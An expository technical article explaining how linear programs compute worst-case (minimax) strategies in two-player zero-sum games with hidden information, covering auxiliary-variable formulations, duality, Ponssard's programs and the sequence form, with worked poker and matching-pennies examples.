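# Linear programs for worst-case play in games with hidden information, and the decision rules they yield

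## The game, private histories and the worst case

In a two-player zero-sum game with hidden information, one player's gain is the other's loss, and each player knows things the other does not. In two-player poker, for example, each player sees their own cards, both see the betting, and one player wins the chips the other loses. Solving such a game means finding a way to play that guarantees as much as possible against any opponent. Fixed habits rarely do this, since an opponent who learns them can exploit them. Good play therefore usually involves choosing actions at random with definite probabilities, such as bluffing with a particular hand one time in five.

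A player must choose those probabilities now, against an opponent who knows things the player does not and will reply as harmfully as possible. One method is to express the most harmful reply as a set of linear inequalities, then find the probabilities by solving a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. Throughout, player 1 maximises and player 2 is the opponent.

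### States, observations and histories

Researchers in planning call the general model a zero-sum partially observable stochastic game, or zs-POSG. Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, build it from these parts:

- a finite set of hidden states, and a distribution b from which chance draws the first one;
- a finite set of actions for each player;
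- a finite set of private observations for each player, and a set of public observations that both players see;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state and each combination of observations, given the current state s and the two actions a1 and a2;
- a reward r(s, a1, a2), which player 1 receives and player 2 pays;
- a horizon, the number of stages before play stops.

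At each stage, both players act simultaneously, player 1 receives the reward, and chance draws the next state together with the observations. Neither player sees the state, and neither sees the reward unless an observation reveals it. The 2025 definition also has a discount factor, which shrinks later rewards. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) omits the discount factor and adds up the rewards. The formulas below also omit it.

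Players in this model move simultaneously, but the model can also represent games with turns, such as poker. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows how to translate in both directions. A game with turns becomes a simultaneous one if the state records whose turn it is and the other player has only an action that does nothing. A simultaneous game becomes a game tree if the players move one after the other and the second player cannot see the first move. Both translations preserve payoffs, so results about zs-POSGs also cover finite game trees, provided the players do not forget what they knew.

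Player 1's private history, written h1, lists each of its actions so far, followed by the private observation it received. Player 2's private history is h2. Both players also know the public history, which the formulas omit where it has no effect. The number of possible private histories grows quickly. With two actions and two private observations, a player has 4 possible histories after one stage and 1,024 after five.

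A decision rule d1 for player 1 gives the probability d1(a1 | h1) of taking each action a1 after each history h1 at a given stage. A policy π1 is a sequence of decision rules, one for each stage. The two players' policies together determine the expected total reward, V(π1, π2).

Hidden-choice matching pennies is a small example. Player 2 secretly picks heads or tails at stage 0, and player 1 guesses at stage 1. Player 1 gets +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. The game comes from *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022), where the players' names are swapped. Written as a zs-POSG, it has three states: a starting state, and one state for each side of the coin to record the pick. The only observation is a blank. Player 1's action at stage 0 and player 2's action at stage 1 have no effect.

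### The worst case

Fix a policy π1. A best response is a policy of player 2 that makes V(π1, π2) as small as possible, and the payoff left over is the worst-case value of π1:

worst-case value of π1 = min over π2 of V(π1, π2)

This is a severe test because player 2 knows every probability in π1 and its own history h2. It does not know h1 or the outcomes of player 1's randomising.

Two facts make the minimum easier to handle. First, player 2 has no need to randomise against a fixed policy because, as Escudie and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper, the payoff is then a weighted average of the payoffs from player 2's actions, and no average lies below its smallest term. Second, Delage and colleagues observe that the replying player can work out its best continuation at each of its own histories independently of the others. The linear programs of the next section rely on this independence.

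The value of the game is the largest worst-case value any policy of player 1 can reach. For hidden-choice matching pennies it is 0. A policy's exploitability is the value of the game minus the policy's worst-case value. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, measure it as the amount a best-responding opponent collects above its equilibrium payoff. In a zero-sum game the two measures are equal. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the policy belongs to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other.

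### What the minimax theorem and Kuhn's theorem are for

Suppose player 2 had to commit first and player 1 replied. Player 1 could hardly do worse than when it commits first itself, and one might expect it to do better. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 rules that out. In a finite zero-sum game with randomised strategies,

max over π1 of min over π2 of V(π1, π2) = min over π2 of max over π1 of V(π1, π2)

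So a player loses nothing by committing to the right probabilities and letting the opponent know them. The theorem also implies that the game has a single value for both players, and that a policy with the best worst case is an equilibrium policy. In practice, it can be used to bound how far a policy is from optimal. Any policy of player 2 sets an upper limit on what player 1 can guarantee, and any policy of player 1 sets a lower limit. Neither policy is further from optimal than the gap between these limits.

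Von Neumann's theorem does not apply directly to policies. Its randomised strategies are mixed strategies, in which the player draws one complete deterministic plan before play starts and then follows it. A policy is a behavioural strategy, in which the player makes a fresh random choice at every history. Expected payoff is linear in the weights of a mixed strategy but not in a policy's action probabilities, because the chance of reaching a late stage is a product of earlier action probabilities. Von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* works through this difficulty on a small tree. An argument that needs linearity therefore fails on policies unless something connects the two kinds of strategy.

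Harold Kuhn's 1953 theorem connects mixed strategies to behavioural strategies. A player has perfect recall if it never forgets its own actions or anything it has observed. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) states the full theorem: a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy, one that reaches each point of the game tree with the same probability. Most textbooks prove only that perfect recall is sufficient, which is enough for a zs-POSG. A zs-POSG has perfect recall by construction because h1 and h2 contain everything each player has done and seen. The minimax theorem therefore also applies to policies.

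Even in tiny games, a policy requires far fewer probabilities than a mixed strategy. In Kuhn poker, played with three cards and a single possible bet, each player faces six situations with two actions in each. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to 2⁶ = 64 plans, while a policy needs six probabilities, one for each situation.

Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)*, gives a one-player example of what goes wrong without perfect recall. The player moves twice and, at the second move, has forgotten the first. If it picks a whole plan at random in advance, it can go left both times with probability one half and right both times with probability one half. It cannot reproduce this by randomizing separately at each move, because two independent choices that sometimes come out left-left and sometimes right-right must sometimes come out left-right as well.

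### Linear programs and the matrix game

A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. In the standard form given by von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, it reads

maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0

where A is a matrix, b and c are vectors of given numbers, and x is the vector of variables. Every such program has a dual, with one variable for each inequality of the original:

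minimise b·y subject to Aᵀy ≥ c and y ≥ 0

The dual problem is to find the tightest upper bound that can be proved by adding multiples of the original inequalities. For the program "maximise x1 + x2 subject to x1 + 2x2 ≤ 4 and 3x1 + x2 ≤ 7", with both variables non-negative, adding 2/5 of the first inequality to 1/5 of the second gives x1 + x2 ≤ 3. The feasible choice x1 = 2, x2 = 1 reaches this bound, so the multipliers 2/5 and 1/5 solve the dual.

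Every such bound is valid because c·x never exceeds b·y when x and y satisfy their constraints. This is called weak duality. Strong duality is much less obvious. If both programs have feasible solutions, their optimal values are equal, so the best bound is exact.

Now take a game with one simultaneous move. Player 1 picks a row i of a payoff matrix, player 2 picks a column j, and player 1 receives the entry a(i, j). If player 1 chooses rows with probabilities x(i), column j yields an expected payoff of Σᵢ x(i) a(i, j). Player 2's harmful reply is the column with the smallest such number. A minimum inside a maximisation is awkward, but there is another way to describe it: the minimum of a list is the largest number that is at most every entry in the list. So bring in one extra variable v and solve

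maximise v
subject to v ≤ Σᵢ x(i) a(i, j) for every column j,
Σᵢ x(i) = 1 and x(i) ≥ 0 for every row i

The constraints keep v at or below the payoff of x against every column, so maximising v raises it to the lowest of these payoffs. At the optimum, x is a mixture with the highest worst-case payoff, and v is that payoff. Player 2 chooses a mixture of columns to minimise a number u that is at least the payoff of every row against that mixture. This problem is the dual of player 1's. Both problems are feasible, because any mixture works with a small enough v or a large enough u, so strong duality gives v = u at the optimum, which proves the minimax theorem for matrix games.

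In October 1947, George Dantzig described his first ideas on linear programming to von Neumann, who responded with a lecture on duality and conjectured that it was equivalent to his minimax theorem. Von Stengel shows that Dantzig's classic derivation of duality from minimax was incomplete and that repairing it takes real work. The derivation of minimax from duality, which is the one used for games, has no such gap.

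Kubicek and colleagues give a variant of matching pennies in which player 1 gets 1 if both players choose heads, 2 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. Let x be the probability that player 1 chooses heads, and v the expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee. Player 1's program maximises v subject to v ≤ x, the expected payoff against heads, and v ≤ 2(1 − x), the expected payoff against tails. The two bounds are equal at x = 2/3, where v = 2/3. In the solution to player 2's program, player 2 also chooses heads with probability 2/3, which limits player 1's expected payoff to 2/3.

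### Why backward induction on a player's own history fails

In principle, the matrix program already solves every finite zs-POSG, with a row for each complete plan of player 1 and a column for each complete plan of player 2. Kuhn poker gives a 64 by 64 matrix, which is easy to solve. But the number of plans grows exponentially in the number of histories, which in turn grows exponentially in the number of stages, so this approach is infeasible for games much larger than toy examples.

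The usual way to avoid such growth is backward induction, which starts at the last stage, finds the best move and its value in each situation, and uses those values to choose moves one stage earlier. This works in chess, where the value of a position depends only on what can still happen. It also works for a single decision-maker who cannot see the state. As Garrido-Merchán explains, everything that bears on the hidden state is in that player's history, so the player needs only a probability distribution over states, given the history. With two players, such a distribution is not enough, because player 1 must also predict player 2's next move, which depends on h2, and player 1 has never seen h2.

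Player 1 can put probabilities on h2 as well only if it knows how player 2 has been playing. Suppose player 2 moves first and unseen in the variant with the double payoff for tails. Player 1 should guess heads if player 2 picked heads with probability above 2/3, and tails if that probability was below 2/3. The rules of the game do not specify this probability. It depends on the decision rule player 2 used one stage earlier, and player 2 was free to choose a different rule.

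The Coin Toss game in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates the point more clearly (the players' names are swapped here too). Chance flips a fair coin, and only player 2 sees the result. Player 2 can either sell the coin, gaining 50 cents if it landed heads and losing 50 cents if it landed tails, or play on. If player 2 plays on, player 1 guesses the side, winning a dollar if right and losing a dollar if wrong.

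Suppose player 1 considers only that the coin was fair, and so guesses heads half the time. Playing on is then worth nothing on average to player 2, whether the coin landed heads or tails. Player 2 sells for 50 cents when it has heads and plays on when it has tails, gaining an average of 25 cents per game. Player 1 can do better by guessing heads less often. If it guesses heads with probability q, playing on is worth 1 − 2q dollars to player 2 with heads and 2q − 1 dollars with tails. At q = 1/4 those amounts are 50 cents and minus 50 cents, the same as the sale prices, so player 2's average gain falls to zero. Guessing heads half the time therefore has an exploitability of 25 cents.

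If the two sale prices are swapped, the right q becomes 3/4. Player 1's history when guessing is the same as before, and so is everything that can follow from the guess. The only difference is in an option that player 2 has already turned down, and this reverses player 1's best play. A table of values indexed by h1 alone therefore could not reflect the change.

According to Delage and colleagues, backward induction works only if each subproblem contains enough information to predict the next reward and the next subproblem, its solution connects with the solutions of later subproblems, and the result is a strategy that a player can follow. Player 1's own history is not enough for prediction, for the reasons just given. The pair (h1, h2) is a better predictor once both decision rules are known, but player 1 never sees the pair, so it must choose one set of probabilities at h1 and use it whatever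 h2 player 2 holds. A complete record of both players' past decision rules is enough for prediction, and stage-by-stage methods use a condensed form of that record, the occupancy state.

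## Turning the worst case at each opponent history into linear constraints

In a game with a single stage, chance alone determines the probabilities player 1 should put on h2, while in a long game they depend on earlier play. Chance draws a hidden state s and the two private histories h1 and h2 from a joint distribution that both players know. Each player then takes one action, and player 2 pays player 1 the reward r(s, a1, a2). This short game is enough to show how a linear program can represent an opponent who knows something player 1 does not.

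### The worst case as a sum of minima

Suppose player 2 holds h2 and takes action a2. Player 1's expected payoff is then

Q(h2, a2) = Σ Pr(s, h1 | h2) d1(a1 | h1) r(s, a1, a2), summed over s, h1 and a1

The rewards and the probabilities Pr(s, h1 | h2) are fixed numbers, so Q(h2, a2) is a weighted sum of player 1's action probabilities. In other words, it is linear in d1. If player 2 follows a decision rule d2, the expected payoff of the whole game is the sum over h2 and a2 of Pr(h2) d2(a2 | h2) Q(h2, a2). The worst case for player 1 is

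worst-case value of d1 = Σ Pr(h2) min over a2 of Q(h2, a2), summed over h2

This formula replaces one minimum over whole decision rules with a separate minimum at each history. The two are equal because a decision rule can assign any action to any history, and player 2's action at one history does not affect the probability of another history or the payoffs there. Player 2 can therefore reach the sum by taking a minimising action at every history, and it cannot push the payoff lower, since randomising does not help it at any history.

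### One variable for each opponent history

The matrix-game program replaced a single minimum with a variable v that could not exceed any entry in a list. Here there is one list for each h2, so the program needs one auxiliary variable v(h2) for each:

maximise Σ Pr(h2) v(h2), summed over h2
subject to v(h2) ≤ Q(h2, a2) for every h2 and every a2,
Σ d1(a1 | h1) = 1 for every h1, summed over a1, and d1(a1 | h1) ≥ 0

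The variables are the probabilities d1(a1 | h1) and the numbers v(h2). Every constraint is linear in them, and so is the objective.

The constraints keep v(h2) from exceeding the smallest Q(h2, a2), and maximizing the objective makes the two equal at every history with positive probability. If v(h2) were below that minimum by an amount g at such a history, we could raise it by g and leave everything else unchanged. All the constraints would still hold, because v(h2) appears only in the inequalities for h2, and the objective would rise by Pr(h2) g, so the solution could not have been optimal. At an optimum, the objective therefore equals the worst-case value of d1, and d1 has the highest worst-case value of any decision rule.

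At a history with probability zero, v(h2) can lie below the minimum without lowering the objective. The general result is in Stein (2025), *A tutorial on properties of the epigraph reformulation*. Stated for maximisation, it is that the original problem and the problem with auxiliary variables have the same optimal value and the same optimal decisions, provided the objective never falls when an auxiliary variable rises. Stein also points out that the auxiliary variables can be arbitrarily bad, so the feasible set is unbounded, and some algorithms require a bounded one. In a game, this can be fixed by requiring each v(h2) to be at least the smallest reward in the game, since no minimum can be lower than that.

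### A worked example

Player 2 privately sees L or R, each with probability 1/2. Player 1 sees nothing, and plays T with probability x and B with probability 1 − x. Player 2 replies l or r. Player 1 receives:

| | L, reply l | L, reply r | R, reply l | R, reply r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Player 2 has two possible histories, L and R, so the program has two auxiliary variables:

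maximise ½ v(L) + ½ v(R)
subject to v(L) ≤ 3x and v(L) ≤ 1 − x,
v(R) ≤ 2(1 − x) and v(R) ≤ 2x,
0 ≤ x ≤ 1

The two bounds cross at x = 1/4 under L and at x = 1/2 under R. Player 1 must choose one x for both cases, so it cannot maximize both v(L) and v(R). Between 1/4 and 1/2, raising x lowers v(L) at a rate of 1 and raises v(R) at a rate of 2, so the overall value increases. Beyond 1/2, both variables fall. The solution is therefore x = 1/2, with v(L) = 1/2, v(R) = 1 and a value of 3/4.

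By contrast, an opponent who cannot see whether chance drew L or R must give the same reply in both cases. On average, it loses ½ · 3x + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 + x/2 if it replies l, and (1 + x)/2 if it replies r. The second amount is always smaller, and it is highest at x = 1. Player 1 should therefore always play T, which guarantees an average payoff of 1.

If player 2 can see whether L or R holds, always playing T guarantees player 1 only 0, because player 2 can reply r under L and l under R, and player 1 gets 0 in both cases. When using this rule against an informed opponent, it is a mistake to average over L and R before taking the minimum. Averaging first forces player 2 to use the same reply under both, so the result is at least as large as the true worst case. In this example, it gives 1 instead of the correct value of 0.

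### When the construction fails

The argument for v(h2) relied on an objective that rewards a high v(h2). Changing "maximise" to "minimise" would therefore not find player 1's worst possible rule. The constraints only limit v(h2) from above, so the solver could lower it without limit, and the program would have no optimal solution.

Linear constraints also fail when the payoff involves a maximum instead of a minimum. Suppose that in the example player 2 is hostile under L but helpful under R, where it picks the reply that is best for player 1. Then v(R) should be the larger of 2x and 2(1 − x). Requiring v(R) to be at most both numbers would give the smaller. Instead, v(R) should have to satisfy at least one of these bounds, but a list of linear inequalities that must all hold cannot express "at least one". *Tips and tricks*, Bhatia's tutorial for the optimisation language JuMP, also warns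 that the usual reformulation works for t ≤ min{x, y} but not for t ≤ max{x, y}.

With the helpful player 2 under R, player 1's payoff rises to 9/8 at x = 1/4, falls to 3/4 at x = 1/2 and rises again to 1 at x = 1. A single linear program cannot represent this payoff, because the best value attainable at each x can never have two separate peaks. One solution is to solve a program for each reply the helper might choose and keep the best answer, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of histories. Another is to add variables that can only be 0 or 1, which switch constraints on and off. Bhatia describes the usual method, which adds a large constant M to the bound that should not apply. The answer may be suboptimal if M is too small, and the solver may make numerical errors if M is too large.

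The construction also needs Q(h2, a2) to be linear in d1. Suppose player 1 draws its action twice, independently and with the same x, and receives 1 only if T comes up both times. The payoff is x², and the constraint becomes v ≤ x². The points x = 0, v = 0 and x = 1, v = 1 satisfy it, but their midpoint, x = 1/2, v = 1/2, does not, because x² is then 1/4. Linear inequalities cannot describe this set, because if two points satisfy them, so does the midpoint. The argument that v rises to its bound does not use linearity, so it still holds, but the program is no longer linear. The same problem arises in games with several moves, and the sequence form deals with it by changing the variables.

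### The number of constraints

Complete plans offer another correct way to write the one-stage problem, with a single variable v that is at most the payoff against each plan of player 2. In the example there are four plans:

- l under both L and R, which pays player 1 an average of 1 + x/2;
- l under L and r under R, which pays 5x/2;
- r under L and l under R, which pays 3(1 − x)/2;
- r under both, which pays (1 + x)/2.

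At x = 1/2 these payoffs are 5/4, 5/4, 3/4 and 3/4, so the smallest is 3/4, as before. The opponent who cannot see can use only the first and last plans.

Each plan's constraint is a sum of constraints from the shorter program, one for each history, weighted by Pr(h2). For the plan "r under L and l under R", for example, adding half of v(L) ≤ 1 − x to half of v(R) ≤ 2(1 − x) gives ½ v(L) + ½ v(R) ≤ 3(1 − x)/2. The separate inequalities therefore imply every plan's constraint, and listing the plans means writing out every combination of those inequalities.

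With n histories and k actions at each, the program with auxiliary variables has n of these variables and nk inequalities, while the program with complete plans has kⁿ inequalities. The example has two histories and two actions, so both programs have 4 inequalities. With ten histories and three actions, the numbers are 30 and 59,049. With 1,024 histories and two actions, the program with auxiliary variables has 2,048 inequalities, while the number of complete plans has 309 digits.

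### The dual program is player 2's problem

A solution to the program tells player 1 how to play. To prove that no other rule does better, one can add up the constraints. In the example, take v(L) ≤ 1 − x with weight 1/2, v(R) ≤ 2(1 − x) with weight 1/8, and v(R) ≤ 2x with weight 3/8. The sum is

½ v(L) + ½ v(R) ≤ ½(1 − x) + ¼(1 − x) + ¾x = ¾

The x on the right cancels, so no choice of x can secure more than 3/4.

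These weights also give player 2 a strategy. Each weight belongs to one history and one reply, and dividing it by the probability of the history, 1/2, gives the probability of that reply after that history. Player 2 plays r with probability 1 under L, and l with probability 1/4 and r with probability 3/4 under R. Against this strategy, T earns player 1 ½ · 0 + ½ · ¾ · 2 = 3/4 and B earns ½ · 1 + ½ · ¼ · 2 = 3/4, so player 1 cannot earn more than 3/4.

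The same steps work in general. Multiply the inequality for h2 and a2 by a weight y(h2, a2) ≥ 0, and add up all the inequalities. The variable v(h2) can be positive or negative, so the left side equals the objective for every choice of v only if the weights at h2 add up to exactly Pr(h2). The weights can then be written as y(h2, a2) = Pr(h2) d2(a2 | h2) for some decision rule d2 of player 2. The right side becomes player 1's expected payoff when the players use d1 and d2. The best upper bound comes from the d2 that leaves player 1 the smallest payoff when player 1 replies as well as it can, so the dual program is

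minimise Σ Pr(h1) w(h1), summed over h1
subject to w(h1) ≥ Σ Pr(s, h2 | h1) d2(a2 | h2) r(s, a1, a2) for every h1 and every a1, summed over s, h2 and a2,
with d2 a decision rule of player 2

The dual is player 2's worst-case problem, with one auxiliary variable w(h1) for each history h1 of player 1. Minimisation lowers w(h1) to the largest payoff player 1 can get at h1. By strong duality, the two optimal values are equal. In the example, player 1 has only one history, so the dual has a single auxiliary variable w, whose optimal value is 3/4.

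The dual gives player 2 more than a best response. When player 1 plays T and B equally often, player 2 strictly prefers r under L, because it loses 1/2 with r and 3/2 with l. Under R, it loses 1 with either reply, so always replying r is one best response. But if player 2 always replied r, player 1 could earn 1 by switching to T. The dual gives the mixture under R that removes player 1's incentive to switch.

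MOSEK, an optimisation software company, explains in its modelling handbook that, under mild conditions, dual values also measure how much the optimal value changes when a constraint loosens slightly. In a game, the dual value of an inequality is the probability that player 2 holds that history and gives that reply. Suppose player 1 received an extra 0.1 whenever player 2 replied r under R. This happens with probability 3/8, so the value should rise by 0.0375. Solving the changed program confirms this, with x falling to 0.475 and the value rising to 0.7875. A small extra payment for l under L would change nothing, because player 2 never gives that reply.

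### Ponssard's sequential games

Jean-Pierre Ponssard used a program of this kind in *A Note on the L-P Formulation of Zero-Sum Sequential Games* (1974). He considered a game in which chance picks k, player 1 sees k and makes a move i, and player 2 sees i but not k and replies with j. His program used the players' behavioural strategies instead of complete plans, with player 1's as its variables and player 2's as the variables of its dual. With ten possible chance moves and three actions for each player, the program has a 33 by 19 matrix, while listing complete plans gives one of 59,049 by 27.

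In this game, unlike in the L/R example, the probability of each opponent history depends on the strategy player 1 is choosing, because player 2's information is player 1's own move. An objective of the form Σ Pr(i) v(i) would therefore multiply two unknowns. Ponssard's objective is instead an unweighted sum of variables u(i), one for each move, where each u(i) already includes the probability that player 1 makes that move. The constraints use the joint probabilities of k and i, which are linear in player 1's strategy, so the whole program stays linear.

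A small game shows the difference between the two kinds of variable. Player 1 holds a weak or a strong card, each with probability 1/2, and can stop, for a payoff of 0, or go on. If player 1 goes on, player 2 chooses between two replies. The first gives player 1 a payoff of 1 with either card. The second gives −1 with the weak card and 2 with the strong one. (The payoffs come from an example by Ponssard and Sylvain Sorin that has no cards.) Player 1 should always go on with the strong card, and half the time with the weak one. Player 1 then goes on with probability 3/4, and when it does, either reply gives it an average payoff of 1. The variable for going on is u = 3/4 · 1 = 3/4, which is also the value of the game.

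Ponssard used the program to give a new proof of a known result about such games. If player 1 had to move without seeing k, the value of the game, plotted against the probability of the weak card, would be 1 up to a probability of 1/3, then fall in a straight line to 0 at 2/3 and stay there. The value of the real game is the lowest concave curve on or above this plot. That curve is 1 up to a probability of 1/3, then falls in a straight line to 0 at probability 1. At probability 1/2, the game is worth 1/2 if player 1 can't see the card and 3/4 if player 1 can, so seeing it is worth 1/4 to player 1.

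### Private information on both sides

*The LP Formulation of Finite Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information* (Ponssard and Sorin, 1980) treats games in which both players have private information. Chance draws a type r for player 1 and, independently, a type s for player 2. The first lemma is the program given above, with one variable for each type of player 2 in the objective, and its proof takes the minimum separately at each type. Ponssard and Sorin then replaced player 1's action probabilities with joint probabilities of action and type. After this change, the program's matrix contains only payoffs, the probabilities of player 1's types appear only on the right side of the constraints, and those of player 2's types appear only in the objective.

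Ponssard and Sorin used this to prove that the value is concave in the probabilities of player 1's types and convex in those of player 2's types. The value is also piecewise bilinear, meaning that one can divide the two sets of probabilities into finitely many pieces so that, on each pair of pieces, the value is linear in either set while the other is held fixed.

The L/R example shows half of this. Let q be the probability of L. When q is at most 2/3, the best x is 1/2 and the value is 1 − q/2. Above 2/3, the best x is 1/4 and the value is 1/2 + q/4. The value is therefore convex in q, with two straight lines that meet at a low point of 2/3. Player 1's best rule stays the same along each line, so player 1 needs to know only whether q is above or below 2/3. Ponssard and Sorin show that, in general, player 1's optimal strategy can stay constant on each piece as the probabilities of player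 2's types change.

Assuming independent types is too restrictive for a zs-POSG, where h1 and h2 usually carry information about the same hidden state. *Some Results on Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information*, a second paper by Ponssard and Sorin, lets a single chance move determine what both players learn. The program barely changes, and its objective is the unweighted sum of the auxiliary variables, each of which already includes the probability of player 2's information, as in Ponssard's 1974 program. Convexity and concavity still hold, but only along changes in the probabilities that one player's information could produce.

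These programs allow a game of any length after the chance move, but i and j then stand for complete plans for the rest of the game. The programs avoid listing combinations of replies across the opponent's initial types. However, they still list combinations across everything the players learn later, and that list grows exponentially. *An LP Approach for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Repeated Bayesian Games* (Li, Langbort and Shamma, 2017) avoids this growth for games in which types stay fixed and all actions are public, by adding auxiliary variables for the later histories as well.

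## Many moves: the sequence form

The one-stage program is linear because each player moves only once. With several moves, a program written in action probabilities is no longer linear, and one written in complete plans is exponentially large. The sequence form describes the same strategies with different variables, which makes the program linear and small.

Kuhn poker is a convenient example. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. Player 1 then checks (passes) or bets one more chip. After a bet, player 2 folds and loses its first chip, or calls by matching the bet. After a check, player 2 can check or bet, and if it bets, player 1 must fold or call. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. Player 1 wins or loses 2 chips when somebody calls, and 1 chip otherwise.

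In a game tree, the counterpart of a private history is an information set, a set of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has six information sets, one for each card at its first move and one for each card after it checks and player 2 bets. Player 2 also has six, one for each card after a check and one for each card after a bet.

### Why action probabilities multiply

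The expected payoff is a sum over the leaves of the tree, the points where play ends. Each leaf contributes its payoff times the probability of reaching it, which is the product of the probabilities along the path. *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games* (Farina, 2023) gives an example from Kuhn poker. With a certain card, player 1 checks with probability 0.1 and folds to a later bet with probability 0.8. Player 2 bets after a check with probability 0.4. Each deal of two cards has probability 1/6, so play ends at this fold with probability 1/6 · 0.1 · 0.4 · 0.8. Player 1 chooses both the 0.1 and the 0.8, so player 1's problem contains a product of two variables.

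This matters when we average two policies. Suppose one policy always checks with the queen and then calls, while another always bets the queen and would fold if it had checked. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that checks half the time and then calls half the time, so it checks and calls with probability 1/4, whereas a player who tosses a coin to choose between the two policies does so with probability 1/2. So the payoff of the averaged policy is not, in general, the average of the two payoffs, and linear constraints cannot describe it.

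### Realization plans

A sequence lists the actions a player takes on the way to some point in the tree, along with the information sets where the player takes them. A realization plan x assigns to each sequence σ a number x(σ), the product of the player's probabilities for those actions. In Farina's example, "check, fold" gets the number 0.08, and the leaf's probability becomes 1/6 · 0.08 · 0.4, which now contains only one of player 1's variables.

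These numbers cannot be arbitrary. Write σ(I) for the sequence that leads player 1 to information set I, and ∅ for the empty sequence, which contains no actions. A realization plan satisfies

x(∅) = 1 and x(σ) ≥ 0 for every σ,
Σ x(σ(I)a) = x(σ(I)) for every I, summed over the actions a at I

These are flow constraints: the weight that arrives at an information set must leave through its actions. In Kuhn poker there are two for each card c of player 1:

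x(c, check) + x(c, bet) = 1
x(c, check, fold) + x(c, check, call) = x(c, check)

Every policy satisfies the flow constraints because its probabilities at each information set add up to 1. Conversely, any solution x defines a policy in which the player takes action a at I with probability x(σ(I)a) / x(σ(I)). Multiplying these ratios along a path cancels the intermediate terms and leaves x(σ). *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games* (von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman, 2002) also shows that two mixed strategies reach every point with the same probability, whatever the opponent does, exactly when they have the same realization plan. Using x therefore loses nothing that affects the payoff.

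In the sequence form, averaging two plans gives the same play as tossing a coin to choose between them. For the two queen plans, the average has x(Q, check) = 1/2 and x(Q, check, call) = 1/2. Dividing the second number by the first gives 1, so the player should always call after checking.

A player never has more sequences than the tree has nodes. In Kuhn poker each player has 12 sequences, not counting the empty one. Player 1 has 27 complete plans, because with each card it can bet, check and then fold, or check and then call. (The earlier count of 64 counted separately any plans that differ only in what player 1 does after a check it never makes.) Player 2 needs an answer to a check and an answer to a bet for each card, which gives 4³ = 64 plans. Even after equivalent plans are merged, the trees that von Stengel and colleagues used for their experiments have on the order of 2^√N plans for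 N nodes, or about a million for 400 nodes.

The idea behind the sequence form appears in Romanovsky's 1962 paper from Leningrad, *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game*, which converted a game with perfect recall into a matrix game with linear constraints on the players' strategies. Abraham Charnes had shown in 1953 how to solve such constrained games by linear programming. English-speaking researchers overlooked Romanovsky's paper for decades, and the sequence form became widely known through von Stengel's *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (1996).

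### One program for both players

Let y be player 2's realization plan. For a sequence σ of player 1 and a sequence τ of player 2, let A(σ, τ) be the payoff at the leaf where both sequences end, times the probability of the chance moves on the way there. If several leaves share the same two sequences, A(σ, τ) is the sum over them, and if there are none, it is zero. The expected payoff is then

xᵀAy = Σ x(σ) A(σ, τ) y(τ), summed over σ and τ

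This is bilinear, meaning it is linear in either plan when the other is fixed. Kuhn poker has 30 leaves, so A has 30 non-zero entries, while the matrix of complete plans has 27 · 64 = 1,728 entries.

The flow constraints can be written as Ex = e for player 1 and Fy = f for player 2. The matrices E and F contain only 0, 1 and −1, and the vectors e and f are a 1 followed by zeros. If x is fixed, player 2's best response solves

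minimise (Aᵀx)·y
subject to Fy = f and y ≥ 0

The optimal value is the worst-case value of x, which player 1 wants to maximise. The dual of the best-response program has the same value and is itself a maximisation:

maximise f·v
subject to Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx

Player 1 can now choose x and v together:

maximise f·v
subject to Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx, Ex = e and x ≥ 0

Although x is now a variable, every constraint is still linear, because x and v are never multiplied together.

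Researchers reached this program in stages. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo (1992) used sequences for one player but complete plans for the other. Their program had few variables but could have exponentially many inequalities. They solved it with the ellipsoid method, which doesn't need the full list of inequalities, only a violated one whenever one exists. They found violated inequalities by computing the opponent's best response. In 1994 Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel used sequences for both players, which made the size of the program proportional to the size of the game tree. In 1996 they extended the method to two-player games that are not zero-sum. A linear program is not enough for those games, because an equilibrium requires at least one variable in each of certain pairs to be zero.

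### The auxiliary variables again

The vector v has one entry v(I) for each information set I of player 2, and one entry v(∅) for the start of the game. Suppose the sequence τ ends with player 2 taking an action at I. Written out, its inequality is

v(I) ≤ Σ A(σ, τ) x(σ) + Σ v(J)

The first sum runs over player 1's sequences and adds up the payoffs from leaves where player 2 does not move again. The second runs over the information sets J where player 2 may move next. The objective f·v equals v(∅). It is bounded in the same way by the sum of v(J) over player 2's first information sets, plus any payoffs from leaves that play reaches before player 2 moves.

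If player 2 moves only once, there are no later information sets, and the variables v(I) are the auxiliary variables of the one-stage program on a different scale. As in Ponssard's program, v(I) already includes the probability that chance and player 1 allow play to reach I, which keeps the program linear.

For a fixed x, the inequalities describe backward induction for player 2. The induction starts at player 2's last information sets, takes v(I) to be the smallest right-hand side among the actions at I, and uses these values one move earlier. This works because a best-responding player 2, unlike player 1, knows the other player's policy and can work out how likely each position in I is.

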